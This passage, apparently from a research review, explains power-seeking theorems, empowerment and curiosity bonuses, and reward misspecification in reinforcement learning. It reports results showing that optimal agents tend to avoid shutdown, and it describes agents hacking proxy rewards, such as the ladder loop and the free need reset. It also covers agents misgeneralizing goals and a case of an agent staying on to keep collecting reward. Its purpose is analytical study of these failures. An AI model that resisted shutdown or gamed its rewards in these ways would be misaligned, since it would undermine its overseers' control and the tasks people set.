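Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed such a number. They started from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. V*(s) is the value of a state s under the best policy for one reward function. Its average over many reward functions measures how well an agent can do from s if it doesn't yet know which one it will have. With two adjustments, this average becomes POWER, which they spell in capitals:

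POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here γ is the discount, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as the discount approaches 1.

Suppose an agent in state s can step to any of n places and must then stay there forever. The reward of each place is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent picks the best place, so its POWER is the expected maximum of the n draws, which is n/(n + 1). That gives 0.5 for one place, 0.667 for two and 0.8 for four.

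The ranking of states by POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every function rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. To say anything about agents in general, Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that didn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution.

### The power-seeking theorem

Starting from any reward function, they shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way and asked how many of the shuffled versions favour each course of action.

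Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any one of four states, including shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the largest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 an agent maximizing its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown. The count is the same even if the original reward function favoured shutdown.

The general proof swaps rewards between outcomes. Suppose one choice leads to a small set of long-run outcomes, and another leads to a larger set that contains a matching copy of the small one. If a reward function makes the small set better, swapping the rewards of the matched outcomes gives a reward function that makes the larger set better. The swap pairs each reward function that favours the small set with a different one that favours the larger set, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as the small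 one.

In the video game Pac-Man, a player in one position dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions on the same game therefore make it best not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's score. The result has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe its state fully, and it follows a best policy.
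- The shutdown result is about long-run average reward. Another of the theorems covers every discount, but it needs symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy.
- The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match.
- "Most" gives every shuffle equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately.

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and philosophers have since questioned how well the theorems apply to real agents. Turner's later thesis extends the results to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

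In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state that can lead to any of three final outcomes, or to another that can lead to only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the first state has more POWER (0.75 against 0.667). Yet going there is the best move for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. A large enough POWER bonus would make agents with those other reward functions take the detour too.

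### Options and what they are worth

Empowerment is the standard control bonus. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. For a single step,

Empowerment(s) = max [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

where H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which state comes next, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left once the action A is known. The maximum is over ways of choosing actions at random. The score is high when many different states can follow and each follows dependably from some action. The original version for several steps replaces A with a sequence of actions and S′ with the state at the end of the sequence. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, used a later version that counts every state along the way.

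If nothing is random, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. For an agent choosing among final places, it then ranks states in the same order as POWER:

| Places within reach | Empowerment | POWER (uniform rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
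| 4 | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.9990 |
| 2,048 | 11 bits | 0.9995 |

However, empowerment rises by one bit with every doubling, while POWER has almost stopped rising by the last row. A learner that weighs bits of empowerment against task reward could keep collecting options long after extra options had stopped being much use to a planner with an unknown goal.

When actions can fail, even the order can differ. In room A, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. Room B has four outcomes and one action aimed at each. An action reaches its target with probability 0.7 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.1. The reward of every outcome is again drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

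Room A gives 1 bit of empowerment. In room B, the best way of choosing actions is to pick all four equally often, which makes H(S′) 2 bits. The uncertainty left once the action is known is

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(10) = 1.36 bits

so room B gives 0.64 bits. A designer using empowerment would steer the agent to room A.

In room A, the expected best reward is 0.667. In room B, aiming at an outcome with reward r gives an expected reward of 0.7r plus a tenth of the sum of the other three rewards, or 0.6r plus a tenth of the sum of all four. The agent aims at the largest reward, which has an expected value of 0.8, and the expected sum of all four is 2. Room B's expected reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68, so it has slightly more POWER. An ideal planner that had to choose a room before learning its goal would choose B, which is another problem for Hayashi and Takahashi's claim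 that ideal planning maximises empowerment.

Expected best reward and empowerment favour different rooms over a range of hit probabilities. If a hit has probability h, the expected best reward in room B is 0.4 + 0.4h, which exceeds room A's when h is above two-thirds. Empowerment favours room B only when h is above about 0.81.

This is because a miss reduces empowerment more than it hurts the average planner, who may still land on something quite good. How much a miss hurts the planner depends on the rewards. If each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, room B is better, at 0.028 against 0.020. If each outcome instead has a 99% chance of being worth 1, room A is better, at 0.9999 against 0.996, because an agent with certain aim can nearly always avoid a worthless outcome. Empowerment doesn't depend on rewards, so it is higher in room A in every case. It therefore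 suits agents for whom mistakes are worse than missed opportunities.

### Cases where empowerment misjudges control

Turner and colleagues gave cases in which empowerment depends on whether the designer chooses to look ahead an odd or even number of steps. For example, suppose a hub has doors to four rooms, and an agent in a room must return to the hub on its next move. Starting from the hub, the agent could be in any of the four rooms after an odd number of steps, so the hub's empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number it must be in the hub, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The value keeps alternating however far ahead the designer looks. By contrast, the hub's POWER under uniform rewards approaches 0.65 as the discount approaches 1, halfway between the hub's average reward and the expected best reward among the four rooms.

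In another of their cases, empowerment cannot detect that two choices are independent. In a simplified version, an agent visits one of two towns and then one of two harbours. On the first map, each town's only road leads to a different harbour. On the second, each town has roads to both harbours. On both maps, the agent has two possible positions after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But on the second map the agent can choose the better town and also the better harbour. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best route is worth 1.33 on average on the second map and 1.23 on the first, where the choice of town determines the harbour.

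Turner and colleagues noted that measuring control over the whole path instead of its end point could fix such cases. The second map would then score 2 bits and the first 1. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, used a whole-path version and found a different problem, using the example of a robot deciding which controls a person should have for the next three steps.

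- The robot can give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the person flips one or leaves them all alone, which makes 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. None of the person's four possible goals is within reach.
- The robot can instead let the person reach any of the four goals. There are only 13 possible paths, because the person can reach one of four goals at any of three steps, or none. This gives 3.70 bits.

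A robot maximising the person's empowerment would choose the useless board, and enlarging the board could increase the margin without limit. Belikov describes a similar trap in which an agent rewarded for its own empowerment might fixate on a switch with very many settings.

Whether POWER avoids the trap depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose the person's possible goals include every arrangement of the switches, and the person must stay in whatever state the three steps lead to. The board then gives 64 final states and the useful controls give 5. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.985 for the board and 0.833 for the useful controls. For POWER to rank the useful controls higher, somebody has to decide that no one cares about the switches. The thesis that some means serve many goals has the same weakness when it counts every conceivable goal equally.

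These are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared scores in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states and every outcome a possible goal. One score increases with the average chance of reaching a randomly picked goal. In this one-step setting, that average is POWER for agents that each want only one outcome. The score's rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Another score measures how much an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happened. It picked the same best state as empowerment in 57.8% of environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared that to a coin flip, but random picks among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. In environments with no worthless options, an empowerment bonus is therefore a fair but unreliable guide to what helps most goals.

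### Control that a limited agent can use

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy, so it can count options the agent would never discover. Turner and colleagues imagined an environment with an astronomical number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The right has three outcomes, but two of them require a single exact action each, and every other action leads to the third.

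With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows everything earns an expected 0.75 on the right and 0.667 on the left. An agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so the right is worth only 0.5 to it and it does better on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a second version of POWER, which uses the policy the agent would follow for each reward function instead of the best one.

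Research on empowerment makes similar distinctions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) separates potential empowerment, the most control that any sequence of actions could give, from closed-loop empowerment, which counts only the control an agent can achieve with policies that respond to its observations. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control the environment allows, the control an agent believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. A bonus based on the control the environment allows could lead the learner in the example to go right, where it would have almost no actual control.

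*Active Inference* also hypothesizes that exploring raises empowerment, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can do more with them. Curiosity would then be a means to control, much as Bostrom treated information as a means to nearly any goal. The supporting evidence measures the control the agent believes it has. This is a weaker test than measuring its actual control, because an agent can also learn that some of its actions do less than it thought.

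### Three measures of curiosity

Magrans de Abril and Kanai described curiosity as the reverse of empowerment. Empowerment measures information passing from the agent's actions into the world, and curiosity rewards measure information passing from the world into the agent. The most common curiosity reward uses prediction error:

r = −log p( φ(x′) | x, a )

where x is the current observation, a is the action, and φ(x′) is a summary of the observation that follows. The less likely the agent's model thought this outcome, the larger the reward. In practice, most systems use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual summary.

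Information gain instead measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs. If θ stands for the possible settings of the agent's model and D for the new data, it is the divergence between beliefs after and before:

r = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

Learning progress is the improvement in the model's predictions:

r = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats learning progress as an abstract target that prediction error and its change over time can only approximate. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) proved that their measure of learning progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is always at least a fixed multiple of it. The proof relies on assumptions about the noise and the model, and the bound does not guarantee that the measure and information gain rise and fall together.

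Suppose an agent can look ten times, without penalty, at one of three things. The first is a screen that shows heads or tails at random each time, and the agent already knows the odds are even. The second is a card with a fixed mark, equally likely to be red or blue, that affects nothing. The third is a card that shows which of two boxes holds a reward of 1, and the agent may open only one box.

| Object | Total prediction error | Information gain | Value to a planner |
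|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Card with an irrelevant mark | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Card that identifies the box | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

If error is measured as surprise in bits, learning progress equals information gain in this example. Both are better than prediction error because they give no bonus for the random screen. But their formulas depend only on the agent's model, so neither can distinguish the useful card from the irrelevant one.

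### Agents with no reward except curiosity

Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). They also removed the signal that an attempt has ended, because it can reveal the task. In the game Breakout, for instance, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive.

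A curious agent scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games when it summarised observations with features learned by predicting its own actions, and in 70% when it used a fixed random network instead. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other had longer and longer rallies, until the emulator malfunctioned.

The agents also tended to avoid dying. Without the signal that an attempt has ended, death only returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. Staying alive leads to places that can still surprise it. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent plays on, but losing the last life resets the bricks to a familiar wall.

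Turner and colleagues cited these results when they remarked that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy curiosity. This supports Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, since agents with either final goal try to stay alive, but it does not show that a curiosity reward matches a planner's own reasons for seeking information. Survival helped satisfy curiosity only because death led somewhere with little new to see. The same reward could favor dying if every death took the agent to a level it had never seen.

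Burda and colleagues offered another explanation for the good scores, which is that game designers build games so that players make progress by finding new things. Novelty and points may therefore go together more often in games than elsewhere. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

Burda and colleagues also tested a well-known weakness of the curiosity bonus. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, and agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and a button that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, though some agents reached the goal reliably after much longer training. Even a perfect model cannot predict a random channel, so the prediction error never goes away. None of their Atari games had shown the problem.

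Seven years later, Hou and colleagues still described this as an open problem. In one of their tests, an agent drove a car in a valley, and an extra action froze the car and displayed random numbers. They measured the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent visited during training:

| Bonus | Without the noisy action | With the noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
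| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learning-progress reward lost the least coverage when noise was available, as expected from its formula. Its lead over the disagreement bonus was small compared with the variation between runs, and without noise it was well behind. In Montezuma's Revenge it began scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

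### Bostrom's categories and their nearest bonuses

With the formulas in view, the two lists can be set side by side. The pairings are a reconstruction.

| Bostrom's category | Nearest bonus | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A reward for each step alive; indirectly, curiosity and empowerment | Curiosity can favour death if it leads somewhere new |
| Goal-content integrity | None in common use | The usual framework keeps the reward function fixed |
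| Cognitive enhancement | Information gain, learning progress, prediction error | Rewards knowledge that changes no decision |
| Technological perfection | Competence and skill-discovery rewards; empowerment | Rewards skills and options that may serve no goal |
| Resource acquisition | Empowerment; bonuses for collecting items | Counts options without regard to their worth |
| No counterpart | Novelty | Rewards new states even when the agent learns nothing from them |

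Empowerment usually favours survival, because a dead agent has no control over anything. Belikov suggests that limited energy would strengthen this effect. If actions become unreliable or unavailable when energy runs low, empowerment falls, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would learn to avoid low-energy states and recharge regularly. The can-collecting robot behaves the same way, though its final goal is cans rather than control. Belikov proposed this as an experiment and has not yet reported a result.

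The match for technological perfection is looser. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a better state or by changing itself or its environment. Building a tool would count as the second kind of increase. Skill-discovery rewards, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats as an application of empowerment, depend on how well an observer could identify the agent's skill from its path. A robot that performs 16 equally common and clearly different gestures scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits, even if none of them could operate a machine, whereas Bostrom's agent would value a technique for the output it produces.

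Neither Belikov nor *Scaling Empowered Agents* lists an intrinsic reward that corresponds to goal-content integrity. One reason is that in standard reinforcement learning the agent cannot change its reward function, so a bonus for keeping its goals would have nothing to measure. POWER doesn't measure goal preservation either, because it averages over reward functions that each stay fixed. Another reason is that designers improve an agent by changing what it pursues, and a bonus for resisting change would work against training.

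A novelty bonus rewards a visit to a new state even if the agent knows exactly what it will find, so it can reward behavior that a planner would not seek. Suppose a hotel has 500 identical rooms and the agent has a complete plan of the building. Each first visit earns a bonus, though the information gain is zero and a planner with no business in the rooms would stay out. Bostrom's thesis does not predict that capable agents in general would visit every room, although an agent whose final goal was novelty would. The bonus helps real learners because they rarely have such a plan, and a new room usually does teach them something.

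## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end

A planner drops a subgoal as soon as it stops helping, but a reward for the same thing keeps motivating the agent. The agent may only waste time visiting 500 identical hotel rooms, or lose a tenth of its task reward by fetching a key for an unlocked box. Much worse, in some environments it never reaches the goal.

### One step short of the goal

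Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the word conflation for a reward function that mixes the true reward of a state with its value as a means:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the state's true reward, V is its value under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, a number above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best. Marklund and colleagues judge an agent by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting, so V is the sum, over future steps, of the reward minus the best achievable average.

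Their example has three states and two actions, move and stay.

- In the common state the reward is 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay, or move on with certainty.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

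Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, so the agent waits 100 steps on average in the common state. If it always moves on, a round takes 102 steps and earns −1 + 100 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal, as encouragement, and leaves the other two rewards unchanged. Under this proxy, moving on earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. Staying therefore maximizes the proxy, although it is the worst policy under the true reward.

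The payment of 5 is a slight conflation of means and end. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06, because it is one step away from a reward of 100. A mixture with β at about 0.06 gives −0.94 + 5.94 = 5. According to an inequality that Marklund and colleagues prove in their appendix, any payment above 0.99, which corresponds to a β of about 0.02, would trap the agent in this example.

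Their first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step in true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The problem has two causes. The agent cannot visit the high-reward state often, because each visit sends it back to a long wait, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that has a high value but a reward well below average. Without the wait (ε = 1), a round would take three steps, moving on would earn a proxy reward of 35 per step, and the proxy's reward of 5 would do no harm. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work.

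Whether an agent falls into this trap also depends on its discount factor. With a discount of 0.9, staying at the instrumental goal forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 under the proxy reward, while moving on is worth at least 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95. Only agents with a discount above about 0.96 would stay. Making an agent more far-sighted usually helps it reach distant goals, but it can make this mistake worse.

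How the designer uses V matters more than whether the designer uses it. The table shows the average reward per step under four reward functions:

| What the agent maximises | Always moving on | Staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy that pays 5 at the instrumental goal | 1.03 | 5 |
| V as the reward | 1.92 | 97.06 |
| True reward plus the change in V | 0.97 | −1 |

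The last row uses V as a potential, so the additions cancel over a round and the ranking doesn't change, as the invariance theorem for potential-based shaping implies. The agent gains from reaching the instrumental goal but gets nothing extra for staying there. The second-to-last row also rewards the agent for reaching a useful state, but it rewards staying there too.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

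A designer who knows this can avoid rewarding means when writing a reward function by hand. But many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell which is true will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

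The standard learning method assumes that a person prefers the stretch of behavior with the larger total reward. Marklund and colleagues instead model a person who also considers the value, V, of the state in which each stretch ends. If this person compares two single moves from the same starting state, the starting reward is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. The standard method attributes that difference to the rewards of those states. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so the method completely conflates reward with value.

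In the three-state example, this traps the agent under much weaker conditions. With ε at 0.01, staying at the instrumental goal is optimal under the learned reward whenever M exceeds about 1.01. The person in the model makes no mistakes about the future, so better-informed judges would not help. When people compare longer stretches, Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to mix reward and value and to fail in the same way, but they have not proved this.

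Marklund and colleagues found a real instance of this conflation in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once, but it could keep collecting reward for as long as it stayed on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be a clean mixture of r and V.

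They also describe an unusual way an agent could come to avoid shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down. The agent then has a reason to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But on their own account the agent stays on to collect more reward, so survival is still a means, and the agent has mistaken the steps towards shutdown for an end.

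### Needs that an agent can reset

The agent on the ladder could collect reward without limit, so a natural remedy is to cap the total. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a reward modelled on bodily needs. The agent had three needs, to explore, to grasp and to open, each a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew a little with every step. Seeing a new view reduced the need to explore, picking up an object reduced the need to grasp, and operating a door reduced the need to open. The agent's drive was the sum of the squared needs, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. On every step the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose.

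Over an attempt, these gains and losses sum to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. An agent that reached the goal also earned a task reward of up to 1, which shrank the longer the agent took.

The reward is close to potential-based shaping. If the potential is the negative of the drive, the two differ only by a per-step penalty of 1 − γ (here 0.01) times the remaining drive, and by the drive left over at the end, so a designer could reasonably expect the reward to be harmless.

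Metoyer then let some agents reset all three needs to zero with an action that normally did nothing, and rewarded them for the reduction. The agents trained for 2 million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of attempts near the end of training.

In an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which required finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

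In DoorKey, the agents that could reset their needs picked up the key in 73% to 92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their attempts lasted almost until the 640-step limit. Their choices among the seven actions were close to random. Depending on the setting, the reset made up 6% to 27% of their actions, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random. They kept their needs low throughout and collected 93% to 96% of the maximum.

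The agents' behavior was suboptimal even under the reward they were learning from. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a route to the goal on every layout that earned more than 0.75. In DoorKey, when the reset was available, the best routes used it once or twice and still solved the task, earning at least 1.46 in total. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

An agent that maximised the reward perfectly would therefore have solved the task, whereas in Marklund and colleagues' example perfect maximisation traps the agent. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough by accident to collect most of the available relief. Frequent rewards for relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

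A comparison on the same 20 random seeds shows how much depended on the reset being free:

| Reward in DoorKey | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Needs, no reset | 20 |
| Needs, free reset | 1 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The need reward helped considerably until the agent could get it without doing anything useful. Most of that help came from rewarding the first pick-up and the first door. Agents learned the task about as fast whether or not their needs grew back.

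Without the reset, some agents in DoorKey got into the familiar loop of dropping and picking up the key. None of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30 per step. The loop relieved one need while the other two climbed towards their maximum, so it lost reward overall. It disappeared when Metoyer switched off a common rescaling step in the learning algorithm. In the second task, agents went through a phase of repeated pick-ups, but nearly all of them stopped. All these results come from two small tasks and one main configuration of one algorithm. Of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer registered in advance, 9 failed, including the one that looping would spread to the second task.

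### Keys, chests and shields

An agent can overvalue a means that was never rewarded. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a maze of keys and chests that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. Opening a chest uses one key and earns a reward, and picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

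The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Some got distracted by the keys they already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the attempt trying to collect those. Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agents may have learned to pursue keys because they succeeded at collecting keys more often than at opening chests, and the two went together during training. They cited Singh and colleagues' work on evolved rewards, but here no search had put keys into the reward, and the learning algorithm itself produced agents that acted as if collecting keys were the goal.

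In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much contrary experience it takes to prevent agents from collecting too many keys. They trained agents mostly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, and mixed in a varying share of mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents kept over-collecting until the key-rich mazes made up about 10% of the total. Over-collecting loses reward only in those mazes, so if they are 1% of the mix and scores run from 0 to 1, it lowers the average score by at most 0.01, which training can easily fail to correct.

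Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and show it more of those. These methods mostly helped, and the most flexible one prevented the problem at every nonzero share they tested when it was given the exact best possible score. When the same method estimated that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the past results of an agent that has never handled a key-rich maze well don't show that a higher score is possible.

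In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a case where the means stops being useful partway through an attempt. Their agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but each one destroys a monster on contact, so they are useless once the monsters are gone.

Agents trained on 25-step attempts rarely saw a world without monsters. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, at the expense of apples. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step attempts had experienced monster-free stretches and learned that shields were useful only against monsters. After the last monster was gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

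### Taking the usefulness away

The shield experiment also shows how to tell whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end. The experimenter removes whatever makes the thing useful, changes nothing else, and checks whether the agent still pursues it. In the key room, the experimenter would unlock the box and check whether the agent still goes for the key.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a formal version of this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process does not intend to destroy the car, because they would have the same reason to start the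 fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

This definition counts both means and ends as intended, so whether a test can tell them apart depends on which outcome the experimenter guarantees. If the experimenter puts the key in the agent's hand, the agent will stop fetching it whether it wanted the key for its own sake or to open the box. If the experimenter instead guarantees that the box will open, a planner will leave the key alone, but an agent that values the key itself will still fetch it.

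Ward and colleagues applied their test to agents trained on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent still continued to the end of the level, so it was not going there only to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed their route when the coin moved.

Psychologists used similar reasoning to decide whether curiosity is a learned means. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the appeal of exploring does not fade as learned rewards do. By this test, exploration is an end for the animal, although evolution presumably made it one because it was useful.

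Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, produced both patterns in artificial agents. Agents in a small grid learned to walk to a green square because a simulated caregiver rewarded them for arriving. Each step forward had a small penalty. After the caregiver left, following 6,000 attempts, an ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square. A second agent had trained a model to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used the predictions as its own reward once the caregiver was gone. It kept reaching the square as reliably as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

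When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had found loops that the faulty model rewarded. Turning a learned value into a lasting reward preserved both the behaviour and the model's errors.

An agent can lose interest in something even if it wanted that thing as an end. A novelty bonus shrinks as places become familiar, and Metoyer's needs stop producing reward once they reach zero. An agent might therefore lose interest in a thing just when the experimenter makes it useless, but for an unrelated reason. The experimenter can check for this by adding a second group of agents for whom the thing stays useful. If they lose interest too, the loss of interest doesn't show why the agents wanted it.

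### When a means is slow to fade

Persistence is harder to interpret, because an agent may keep pursuing a useless means only until it finds out that the means is useless. Suppose a Q-learning agent has trained for a long time in the room with the locked box, with no bonus for the key. With a discount of 0.9, its estimates are 0.9 for fetching the key and 0.81 for trying the box first, which wastes a step while the box is locked. The experimenter then unlocks the box without changing anything the agent can see.

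Going straight to the box is now worth 1, but the agent's estimate is still 0.81, so it keeps fetching the key. It learns about the change only when it tries going straight to the box by chance. Suppose this happens in 5% of attempts, and each direct try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1. The estimate passes 0.9 on the seventh direct try, after about 140 attempts on average.

| Bonus for the key | Tries of the box before the agent switches | Attempts, on average |
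|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 220 |
| 0.15 | It never switches | It never switches |

An experimenter who watched for 100 attempts would probably see all three agents fetch the key and might conclude that all three valued it for its own sake. After 1,000 attempts, only the agent with the bonus of 0.15 would still fetch it. The agent with the smaller bonus is also rewarded for the key itself, but too little to justify the detour, so the test would class the key as a mere means. The test detects only a reward large enough to outweigh the loss from the detour.

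Longer training can slow the change further. In animal experiments, the longer an action has earned a reward, the less flexibly the animal responds when the experimenter breaks the link between them. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent that behaves the same way. The agent has a flexible policy and a simpler default policy, and is under pressure to keep the two similar. If the reward stops early, the flexible policy adapts quickly. If the reward continues for a long time, the default policy gradually takes over the rewarded behaviour, which then becomes harder to change.

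Psychologists call such behaviour habit, and they distinguish it from the pursuit of a goal by lowering the value of the outcome. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews the classic experiment, in which a rat learns to do something for food and then eats until the food no longer appeals to it. The experimenter then tests whether the rat still performs the action, withholding the food so that the rat can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that acts to get the food should stop at once, but one acting from habit should continue, though it doesn't want the food or, presumably, the action for its own sake. An agent that keeps collecting keys could be like the rat acting from habit.

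The agents in the keys-and-chests and shield experiments also could not learn during the test. Their behaviour did not adjust to the new situation, but the experiments do not show whether it would have after more experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results suggest that it would, since agents that saw enough key-rich mazes during training stopped over-collecting.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. Anyone who ended the experiment during that time would have concluded that its goal was just to chop trees.

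Ward and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness. They prove that behaviour reveals an agent's intentions if the agent would respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. A slow learner would not, so it may persist in a behaviour because of its goals or because of its ignorance.

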